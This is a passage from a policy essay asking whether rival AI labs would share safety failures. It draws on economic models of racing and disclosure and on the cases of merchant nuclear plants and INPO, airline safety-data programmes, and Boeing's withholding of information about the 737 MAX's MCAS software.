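A rival's accident may send customers to the firm that could have prevented it. Suppose the accident would cost that firm $400 million in lost trust and stricter rules but bring it $600 million in profit from the rival's former customers, a net gain of $200 million. If disclosure makes the accident 1 percentage point less likely, g is now −$2 million. With r still at $3 million and e at $2 million, the firm has $1 million to gain and $2 million to lose, so it stays silent even if the information has no other commercial value.

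Whether g is positive therefore depends on whom people blame. When hackers broke into the online retailer Egghead.com in 2000, its customers' angry reaction contributed to its eventual bankruptcy, according to Gal-Or and Ghose. Customers can leave one online shop for another without giving up online shopping. After a reactor accident, people are more likely to turn against nuclear power as a whole. A frontier AI lab could face either reaction. A scandal involving one lab's chatbot might help its competitors, while a catastrophe could bring restrictions on every lab.

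A firm also can't lose more than it has. Trout lists this among the reasons firms take too little care, along with the hope of a government bailout. A company worth $500 million loses at most that amount, even in an accident that does $20 billion of damage. If disclosure makes the accident 1 percentage point less likely, its g is at most $5 million. With the other numbers unchanged, it would stop sharing once s passed 0.3, while a company with $20 billion to lose would share even at full rivalry.

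Trout adds that firms in financial distress may put survival first. Such a firm will give full weight to the competitive cost and almost none to g. A rich lab and a struggling one could therefore decide differently about the same report, even if they compete in the same market and agree about the danger.

### News of failures and news of progress

If a lab reports that a safety test missed a dangerous flaw, its rivals know to check their own tests. Rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are when a lab reports that it has built a much more capable model or stopped work on one. They may speed up or slow down in response, which can make an accident more or less likely. A single report can give rivals both kinds of information, since an account of how an unreleased model misbehaved also reveals that the model exists.

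*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which it assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team wants to finish first and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another.

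If a team learns that a rival is close behind, it knows that even a small cut in precautions could decide the race. With no information about its rivals, it would have less reason to think the same cut would make a difference.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this kind of model leaves out the possibility that one team will respond to another's restraint. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. If both stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

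Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. As the technology advances, the danger of going further eventually outweighs the profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point can be sure its rival will stop too, so neither goes further. Competition may still lead them to go further than a monopolist would, but it doesn't make disaster certain.

Delay makes stopping harder, because a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices. One of the paper's examples shows how much delay the firms can tolerate. If the example's unit of time is a year, continued development leads to disaster after one year on average. Each outcome is worth the following multiple of a firm's current annual profit:

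| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

A firm that stops alone is gambling between the first outcome and the last. The first is so valuable that the gamble beats racing until disaster if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice. If the average delay is longer, both firms racing forever is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own plan. If it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may still wait too long, though the wait gets shorter as news travels faster.

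All of this assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. If a firm fears that its rival might never stop, better information can do harm before it does good. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational.

- If it takes more than about 2.3 years on average to detect a stop, two rational firms may both stop at an agreed time, although they may also race.
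- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Both therefore race until disaster.
- If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worth the risk, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark concluded from the paper that slowing AI development would require companies to share information about their progress and have ways to verify it. But judging by the example, a partial improvement in monitoring could leave companies worse off if they trust one another very little.

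### Pausing and resuming

AI companies could also slow down without stopping for good. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

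In this second model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most capable AI system is ahead of that research. Each firm can race, pause or keep pace with safety research. Two firms can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if the other does. But a firm may develop a system in secret, and its rival finds out only when the firm releases it. The longer that takes, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds.

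The delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. This example applies the paper's formulas to illustrative numbers. Racing makes a firm's profit grow at 40 percent a year, while a rival's racing reduces it at a rate of 20 percent a year. Firms discount future profit at 30 percent a year, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. Once AI is ahead of safety research, the risk of disaster is constant.

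| Rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms keep to a safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 10 percent a year | None; they race even if they learn of each other's progress at once |
| 12 percent a year | About 13 months |
| 15 percent a year | About 3 years |
| 20 percent a year or more | Any delay |

Information about progress makes the most difference in the middle of this range. Below it, racing is so profitable that firms race even when they can see each other's progress. Above it, the danger is enough to restrain each firm even without that information. In the middle rows, openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each firm would still race if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

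The model also implies that sharing failures can either discourage or encourage racing. If the lessons speed up safety research, a safe pace becomes easier to maintain, because racing offers less extra growth. But if they only make it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research, racing becomes more attractive. Rivals may then use some of the added safety to go faster, making g smaller than if they had kept to their old speed.

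## Did nuclear plants stop sharing when they began to compete?

American nuclear plants kept sharing information about their failures through INPO after almost half of them began selling electricity in competitive markets. No owner left INPO, and engineers from competing companies continued to inspect one another's plants. But nobody seems to have measured whether plants reported less or became less frank, and plants usually lost very little by helping a competitor.

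### From monopoly to market

Until the 1990s a utility usually owned everything between the power plant and the customer's meter. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 made it much easier for independent companies to sell electricity wholesale. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the owners of power lines to carry other companies' electricity on the same terms as their own, the kind of access that Otter Tail Power had fought to refuse. States then decided whether customers could choose their supplier, and by February 2001, 24 states and the District of Columbia had taken steps to let them. Regulators also encouraged utilities to sell their power plants, so that the owners of the lines would have no reason to favour their own electricity. Economists call these changes restructuring.

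A plant sold in this way usually became a merchant plant, which sells its power at the market price and has no regulated rate to cover its costs. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was an early example. GPU sold it to AmerGen, a joint venture of British Energy and PECO. PECO was formerly Philadelphia Electric, whose executives had lost their jobs after an INPO panel condemned the company's plans for Peach Bottom. By the end of the 1990s, analysts were citing PECO as an excellent nuclear operator.

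*Nuclear Power in Deregulated Markets* (Numark and MacDougall, 2001) counted 88 of the country's 103 operating reactors in states moving toward retail competition. The figure overstates how many plants had to compete, because it includes states that were only studying the idea, such as Florida and the Carolinas. It also doesn't match the paper's footnote, which gives 49 reactors in states that had acted and 29 in the others, a total of 78.

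The number of reactors that changed hands is a better guide. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that independent power producers acquired 48 of the 103 reactors, 36 between 1999 and 2002 and 12 between 2004 and 2007. The other 55 stayed with their utilities, so researchers could compare the two groups.

### What regulators feared

Regulators worried most about money. Unlike a regulated utility, a merchant owner could not bill its customers for the eventual cost of dismantling a reactor. The NRC therefore required merchant owners to give extra assurance that they would have the funds, according to its *Backgrounder on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation*. A merchant plant also earns nothing while it is shut, which might tempt its managers to put off repairs.

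A few regulators also worried that competition might reduce sharing. In 1999 a committee of senior regulators at the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked a task group to consider how competition might affect safety. The resulting report, *Nuclear Regulatory Challenges Arising from Competition in Electricity Markets* (2001), lists "less co-operation among operators" as a possible problem, but gives no evidence or explanation.

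The task group also warned that operators might tell regulators less, because some information would become commercially sensitive. For example, a trader who learns early that a reactor will stay shut for another month can buy electricity before the price rises. Workers under constant pressure to cut costs, it added, might not tell their managers about safety problems. The task group presented everything on its list as something to watch for, and thought competition could also improve safety if it led to better planning. It suggested that regulators call the operators together and ask how they planned to keep supporting joint work.

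The NRC commissioned a longer study, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), from Bier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin and two consulting firms. Few American reactors had changed owners by then, so the team looked at industries that had gone through a similar change earlier: American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power. They reviewed published research and interviewed managers, regulators and union representatives, then judged which problems might recur at American reactors. They did no statistical analysis of their own.

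Airlines and railways generally had better safety records after deregulation, but other things, such as aircraft technology, had also improved. The problems that Bier and colleagues found came mainly from financial pressure, badly planned mergers, staff cuts and heavy use of contractors. There were also concerns that railways had begun to under-report safety problems. Britain's nuclear industry cut its research spending by well over half in six years, mainly because nobody was ordering new reactors.

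### Research cooperation fell first

The best evidence that competition weakens cooperation comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), through which American utilities jointly fund research. Bier and colleagues cite a survey of 80 utilities by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Twelve left EPRI between 1994 and 1996, and utilities' contributions fell by almost a third. Many utilities were moving money from joint projects to private ones that might give them an advantage over competitors. This happened before any utility had sold a reactor, so the prospect of competition was enough to weaken cooperation.

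Nuclear research seems to have suffered less than EPRI's other work, although Bier and colleagues report this only as a general belief. They explain that utilities saw nuclear safety research as helping the whole industry without giving any single company an advantage. If so, utilities treated safety differently from other technical knowledge even while they were cutting back.

Some people expected nuclear plants to become reluctant to share safety and operating information once they had to compete. Joe Colvin, president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, acknowledged that suggestion in 1997 and replied that nuclear plants generally competed with coal and gas plants, not with one another. Bill Lee, the former chairman of Duke Power, argued that each company still had a competitive interest in every nuclear plant's success. Both men had reasons to reassure the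 public, but economists could accept their argument, because a serious accident would cost every owner money, whoever set the price of electricity.

Bier and colleagues expected companies to start charging for some of the knowledge they had once given away. Constellation, which had won one of the first reactor licence extensions, had already set up a business to help other owners get theirs. This kind of knowledge is easier to sell than a report of a failure, because the buyer already knows what result it wants and can judge the seller by its record.

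### Performance after the sales

Davis and Wolfram used monthly records covering 40 years to compare reactors that changed owners with those that didn't. They found that deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors were shut down less of the time. The increase amounted to more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours of extra electricity a year from existing plants.

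This could have made the plants less safe. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed in the two groups of reactors. Comparing merchant plants only with their own past would have been misleading, since the whole industry was getting safer. Numark and MacDougall report that significant safety events fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.03 in 1999, when the sales had barely begun.

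The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose incidents at plants that changed owners fell from 10 a year to 5, while incidents at the other plants fell from 10 to 7. The method attributes a reduction of 2 to the change of owner and treats the other 3 as part of the general trend.

Hausman looked at four measures: fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, workers' exposure to radiation, and malfunctions that caused an unplanned change in a reactor's power. All four fell at merchant plants relative to the others. The size of the effect is uncertain because such events are rare, and none of the measures directly measures the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman's explanation is that a merchant owner loses a lot of profit when a safety problem shuts its plant, so it manages and maintains the plant better. This incentive depends on a regulator willing to shut unsafe plants, and it may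 not hold for a plant that is about to close for good.

Later research cast doubt on the improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-examined emergency shutdowns, the measure researchers had used most, after correcting problems in the data and methods. The effect of a sale became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Competition doesn't seem to have made plants less safe, but the evidence that it made them safer is weak.

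None of these studies measured sharing, and their design could hide a decline in it. If merchant owners had begun to withhold information about their own failures, regulated plants would have lost those lessons too. Regulated plants might even have suffered more, because merchant owners would still have received everything the regulated plants reported. Comparing the two groups could then have made the merchant plants look better.

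### What happened to INPO

According to INPO, every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member. INPO now has 22 members, down from 26 utilities in 2011. Since it reports no departures, mergers probably account for most of the fall.

Peer evaluation also continued. The Deepwater Horizon commission described INPO's inspections as of about 2011, when merchant companies owned almost half of the reactors. Those companies still lent their engineers to inspect other companies' plants, and their chief executives still heard one another's grades. Several Midwestern utilities had even begun to cooperate more closely around 2000, when they set up a joint company to run their reactors, partly to prepare for deregulation.

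Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, said in an interview that every plant had reported the same set of data to INPO since about 2023 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Plants can use the data to compare their performance with the rest of the industry. Place also said that INPO had set out in 2020 to halve, within ten years, the number of events that could lead to something more serious, and that the industry had beaten its target every year.

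This evidence shows that the system survived, though much of it comes from INPO itself. It doesn't show that members are as frank as they were. No published study appears to compare event reporting or peer evaluation before and after restructuring. INPO keeps its reports confidential, and simply counting them would reveal little, because plants had fewer events to report. A researcher with access could check how many of the events that owners had to report to the NRC they also explained to INPO, how quickly and in how much detail. If merchant owners came to explain fewer events than regulated utilities did, or to explain them later or in less detail, that would be the first direct evidence for the objection.

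Even if sharing did decline, competition might not be the cause, since plants can stop learning from one another for other reasons. Hajimu Maeda, chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, once warned its members of a "loss of motivation to learn from others". Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough* reports that participants at the conference blamed this on complacency. Managers who believed their plants were doing well had cut themselves off from the rest of the industry.

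### How much a merchant plant had to lose

Merchant plants had stronger reasons to compete than the old utilities, but helping a competitor still cost them little. Suppose one company's advice saves another's 1,000-megawatt reactor from a ten-day outage. Electricity would have sold for $60 a megawatt-hour during the outage, and nuclear fuel costs $7 a megawatt-hour, both typical figures in Davis and Wolfram's research. Keeping the reactor running adds a little to the electricity supply, which lowers the price slightly, so the company that gave the advice earns less.

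| Fall in the market price | Gain to the company that got the advice | Loss to an adviser with one such reactor | Loss to an adviser with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $12.6 million | $0.14 million | $1.4 million |
| 5 percent | $12 million | $0.7 million | $7.2 million |

A company that owns one reactor loses between 1 and 6 percent of what the other company gains, so s in the previous section's inequality is between 0.01 and 0.06. A monopoly utility would have had an s of about zero, so restructuring barely changed s for a small owner. If the two companies sell in different regional markets, s stays at zero.

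A large owner loses more when the price of electricity falls. With the figures used earlier (g of $4 million, r of $3 million and e of $2 million), an owner would gain $5 million from giving the advice, before subtracting the competitive cost. An owner of ten reactors would withhold the advice if it expected the price to fall by 5 percent, which is most likely when electricity is scarce. But an accident elsewhere would also cost this owner far more than it would cost the owner of one reactor, because stricter rules could affect all ten. Bier and colleagues expected mergers to strengthen owners' interest in safety for this reason. Because of mergers, many lessons also now pass between plants with the same owner, which has good reason to share them.

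Nuclear plants lose little competitive advantage by sharing what they learn, partly because electricity is uniform. Customers can't tell which reactor produced a kilowatt-hour, so a utility that learns to run its reactor better can produce more electricity but can't win customers with a superior product. An AI lab, by contrast, can offer customers a better product if it makes its model more reliable.

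Restructuring also made lessons from other firms more valuable. When a regulated utility's reactor was shut down, the utility ran more expensive plants and could usually recover the cost from its customers. A merchant owner bears the lost income itself, which for a plant with two 1,000-megawatt reactors is $120,000 for every hour that both are shut. The value of what other firms disclose, r, therefore rose along with the competitive cost, and probably by more for most owners.

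INPO had also been running for almost twenty years when the first reactors were sold, so owners already knew what they gained from it, and their staff had spent years inspecting one another's plants. Leaving INPO would have put the owners' insurance at risk. The mutual insurer's discount for good grades was also now worth more, because a merchant owner could keep the money.

The experience of merchant plants therefore counts against the claim that INPO could work only among monopolies. It is much weaker evidence on whether competitors would set up such a body, or whether they would stay frank if sharing a lesson could lose them a large share of their customers.

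### Newcomers with secret designs

The companies now developing new kinds of reactor are more like AI labs. Many are startups, they depend on investors, and each hopes customers will choose its design over the others. In January 2026 Gallier asked Place whether competition between developers, and between their investors, was making it harder for them to work with INPO. Place answered that there was a lot of intellectual property to consider and that developers understandably wanted to protect it. INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements, without which it could not talk to some developers, and was still looking for what Place called "the right level of sharing".

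This is the clearest sign in the nuclear industry that secrecy between rivals hinders sharing. But Place was talking about the companies' designs, and much of what INPO teaches doesn't depend on them. The parts of a new plant that turn the reactor's heat into electricity are often very similar to those in an old one, and people make mistakes at any plant. Developers could share a good deal about pumps, training and maintenance while keeping their reactor designs secret.

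Camacho asked all nine companies in the federal pilot programme about their plans. By April 2026, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's supplier programme, which is separate from full membership. Suppliers in the programme exchange experience with INPO's members and learn from them how their own products perform.

- Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026.
- Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy made no commitment but suggested that they might join an INPO programme. Aalo wanted to know first how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.
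- Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join.
- Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Their silence about rivals proves little, since a company worried about its secrets might not say so to a reporter. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, offered a simpler explanation, which is that new companies question any expense that doesn't help them make money, and those that have never run a reactor haven't seen how INPO could save them money.

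Place replied that INPO does save money. A simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and Place said that costs fall as plants help one another improve. Place accepted that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, but said it had helped start up a very different design in China. INPO had also invited newcomers onto a committee that advises it on their needs. Place's main argument was that all nuclear companies share a reputation.

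Other developers were more willing. Eleven reactor vendors had joined the supplier programme by April, including Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi and Rolls-Royce SMR, which compete for some of the same orders. INPO had nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Rivalry didn't stop these vendors from joining, although it may limit what they are willing to say.

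INPO was partly responsible for the low number in the pilot programme. The Department of Energy authorises the pilot reactors, and INPO has historically had little to do with reactors at the department's sites. In January Place said that INPO hadn't decided what support to offer, and by April it still hadn't spoken to some of the companies.

The startups also had little to exchange, because a company with no working reactor has no operating experience to report and can't yet use most of what others have learned about running one. Its r is therefore low, whether or not it has competitors. Its reluctance could disappear as its first plant nears completion. By then it will also need insurance, and insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

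TerraPower was not one of the nine pilot companies, but it was already in the supplier programme in April and has since gone further. On 21 July 2026 it announced that INPO had accepted it as a member, the first advanced reactor company to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A better test of the objection will come when several such companies are running reactors while still selling rival designs. A company that honestly reported a fault could then lose its next order, a risk that the owners of merchant plants did not face.

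## Why do airlines share safety data when they compete for every passenger?

American airlines share safety data because the data does little to help a rival win passengers, and because the programmes that collect it protect the airlines and employees who supply it. These airlines are the strongest counterexample to the claim that competition prevents sharing. Aircraft makers, however, compete on the design of the product itself, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how that competition can discourage disclosure.

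### Rivals since 1978

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year phased out those controls. New airlines entered, fares fell on many routes, and famous carriers such as Pan Am and Eastern eventually went out of business. The NRC's study of deregulation stresses that safety rules stayed in force.

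Airlines were not good at warning one another of dangers even when the government protected them from fare competition. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told United, but no mechanism existed for telling other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. As with Davis-Besse a few years later, a near miss had revealed the danger in time to prevent the accident.

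### Confidential reports to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people were unlikely to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to act as a third party. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

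Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports, and the *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles them. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and may phone the author to clarify details. If the report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it but don't identify the source. NASA removes all identifying details, returns the part of the form that names the author, and destroys the original. Reports it selects for fuller analysis go into a public database.

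The FAA rewards people for reporting. If a pilot reports a mistake to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The mistake must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year, and it says that no reporter's identity has ever leaked.

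A rival airline can read in NASA's database that a crew misheard an altitude, but it can't tell which airline the crew worked for. Employees can also report mistakes to NASA without their airline's approval, so an airline that would rather keep quiet can't stop its competitors from learning from those mistakes.

### What airlines collect and pool

Airlines also run their own programmes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report mistakes to their employer. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews the reports, and honest mistakes generally go unpunished. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance, an airline routinely analyses data that its aircraft record in flight, such as speed and altitude, to find problems that crews may not have noticed. Rival airlines don't see the details from either programme.

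An airline that studies only its own flights can't tell whether a problem is unusual. Until 2008, no airline had a robust way to compare its safety figures with the rest of the industry's, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in October 2007, now lets airlines make that comparison. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed and may use it only for safety.

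Suppose 3 percent of an airline's landing approaches are too fast, against an industry average of 2 percent. The airline can see both figures through ASIAS and look for the cause. Its rivals can see the average and their own rates, but not the airline's 3 percent.

Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007. By 2019, 47 airlines and five manufacturers had joined, according to NBAA (2019), the business aviation trade association. More than 220 operators now take part, including operators of business jets and helicopters, according to ASIAS. Airlines have also agreed to share in more depth. At first, analysts ran queries across data that stayed on separate private servers. In 2015, participants agreed to let analysts combine different kinds of data about the same flight, which makes the causes of a problem easier to find.

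Some of this work has led to specific changes. The first ASIAS study, of cockpit warnings that a plane was too close to the ground, led to three safety measures. At Denver, planes approaching two parallel runways were setting off one another's collision warnings. After a decade of work, the FAA adopted an approach to one runway at a three-degree angle to keep the planes further apart.

Airlines compete directly, so s in the earlier disclosure inequality is high. When one airline gains a passenger, another often loses one. But v, the commercial value of the safety information to rivals, is close to zero. Knowing how to approach Denver safely doesn't help an airline offer lower fares or better seats. The information airlines keep from one another, such as fare and route plans, has little to do with safety. Merchant nuclear plants, by contrast, have a large v and a small s.

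### Choosing what to fix

Two crashes in 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, killed 340 people. The next year the government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), whose members include airlines, manufacturers and unions. It studies accidents and pooled data, then chooses safety measures for the industry to adopt voluntarily. Executives from competing airlines help lead it. In 2011 one of its chairs was Delta's head of safety, according to AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2011).

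Members see industry-wide analyses, and CAST publishes educational material from its work. Because every airline learns of a safety measure, none gains an advantage from it. An airline may also be more willing to pay for new training if it expects its competitors to do the same.

In June 2024, the government and industry combined CAST, ASIAS and the equivalent teams for private planes and helicopters into a single Aviation Safety Team, according to the FAA's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2025).

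The people who run these programmes still worry about enforcement and public disclosure. Warren Randolph, a senior official at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, said in November 2026 that the accidents of the 1990s had convinced government and industry that they had to work together. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that he called protection from enforcement critical to building trust. A week earlier, the FAA had finalised an order that generally exempts information volunteered to the new team from freedom of information requests, because it was concerned that participants might hold back anything that could later become public. The order doesn't protect information about possible crimes, reckless conduct or deliberate falsification (Ryan, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, 2026).

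### The accident record

In February 1997 a White House commission told the FAA to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 percent within ten years. CAST adopted the same goal and in 2007 reported a fall of 83 percent. Its next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025.

The government also sets yearly limits on deaths aboard American commercial carriers. The figures below, from the Department of Transportation (2023), are deaths per 100 million people on board.

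| Fiscal year | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| 2019 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 2021 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| 2022 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 0.1 (provisional) |

Nobody died on a scheduled American airline in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. *Aviation Safety*, a federal statement of goals, had set a limit of 4.4 deaths per 100 million people flown for fiscal 2025. American carriers fly roughly a billion people a year, so this accident alone amounts to about 6 deaths per 100 million and would put the year over the limit. It also makes CAST's second goal hard to judge, because the result depends heavily on how many years are averaged.

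Less serious accidents have become somewhat more common too. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 16 accidents among North American airlines in 2025, or 1.68 per million flights, compared with a five-year average of 1.33. Worldwide, though, fatal accidents have become rarer over the long term, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

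Sharing accounts for only part of the 83 percent fall, which *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)* attributes to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". During those years, airliners gained better warnings of high ground and other aircraft, and pilots trained in better simulators. These effects are hard to separate because the airlines that shared data were getting the new equipment and training at the same time.

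IATA reports that airlines on its register, which have passed its safety audit, had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while airlines not on the register had 2.55. The gap doesn't show how much the audit itself helped, because well-run airlines are more likely to seek and pass one. The clearest evidence for sharing comes from individual cases such as Denver, where analysts used pooled data to assess a known danger and the FAA then changed the procedure.

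### Shared data that nobody acted on

Before the Washington collision, pilots filed 85 reports with their airlines' programmes between February 2020 and October 2024 about close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress the board's full analysis, including a detailed account of why the warnings failed.

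ASIAS had access to measurements of how close aircraft came to one another but did not actively monitor this data. Planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. PSA, the airline that flew the jet, took part in ASIAS but had no access to those measurements, and it didn't identify the danger. The Army didn't take part. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

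The FAA had the most information. Controllers had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but the agency didn't act. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on warnings among the causes, and the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

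Competition may have added to the danger in another way, since the board criticised how airlines scheduled flights at the crowded airport. But the airlines' pilots had reported the close calls, and secrecy between rivals doesn't explain why nobody moved the route. In November 2026 a task group found that safety gaps remained, including an unresolved conflict over which altitudes apply on helicopter routes, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026).

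### Why the arrangement suits airlines

A crash can scare people away from flying on any airline. In March 2025 Delta's chief executive said that the Washington collision, which involved a flight operated for American Airlines, had hurt bookings across the industry. Passengers can also avoid only the airline involved. ValuJet suffered so much from its 1996 crash that it merged with a smaller carrier and took that carrier's name, AirTran. A rival's crash can therefore bring an airline some new customers, but it can also reduce demand for every airline.

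Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, because this would remind customers that planes crash. Most passengers assume that every large American airline is safe and choose by price, schedule and comfort. An airline therefore gives up very little competitive advantage by helping a rival avoid accidents.

What one airline learns is also likely to help the others, because they buy the same few types of aircraft, land at the same airports and deal with the same controllers. If a warning light on the Boeing 737 confuses one airline's pilots, it may confuse another's.

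The FAA gives airlines less reason to stay silent about hazards. It requires them to have a system for finding and managing hazards, and it can ground an airline that it considers unsafe. ValuJet had to stop flying for more than three months after its crash. An airline can't save much money by ignoring hazards if the regulator is likely to find them anyway. Airlines also value the FAA's promises of leniency because it has the power to punish them.

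### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers share some safety information too. Several take part in ASIAS, and they tell the airlines that fly their planes about faults found in service. But billions of dollars in orders can depend on a new design, and a problem discovered before launch can delay the design or make it less attractive.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that burned much less fuel. The following July American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for years, announced a huge order that included the new Airbus. Boeing dropped its idea of designing a new plane and instead made the 737 MAX by putting larger engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967.

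The new engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly even when the nose wasn't too high.

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would need only a short computer course and no simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if that proved untrue. Drawing attention to MCAS might have led the FAA to require more training. Federal prosecutors and a House committee later established what Boeing had withheld.

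| Information | Who didn't receive it |
|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic | The FAA, airlines and their pilots |
| Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could also act at low speeds | The FAA group that decides how much training pilots need |
| The plane had MCAS at all | Pilots, because their manuals left out any explanation of it |
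| A warning that the plane's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, as Boeing learned in 2017 | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash |

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew regained control by switching off the motor that moves the tail, but they left that out of their written report. The next day a different crew flew the same plane, met the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, in the United States for 20 months.

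Pooling data between airlines could have done little to prevent the first 737 MAX crash, at Lion Air. ASIAS collects data from real flights, and the flaw was in software that most pilots had never heard of. ASIAS did not study the MAX for the risk of unwanted tail movements until 2019, after the crash.

Boeing withheld information about MCAS from its regulator and its customers because extra pilot training would have made the MAX less attractive next to the A320neo. It had little reason to fear that Airbus would copy MCAS, so the case doesn't fit the objection to an AI version of INPO, which assumes that firms stay silent to keep secrets from rivals. In the terms of the inequality, competition raised the exposure cost, e, rather than s·v. Hiding Boeing's name from its rivals would not have removed this pressure, because Boeing feared the reaction of the regulator and customers, who needed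 the information.

The House committee found that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to Boeing's decisions. Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, since the regulator had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. But the case shows that a strong shared interest in avoiding crashes may not be enough to prevent them. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than simulator training would have, and the company evidently didn't expect them.

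### Is an AI lab an airline or an aircraft maker?

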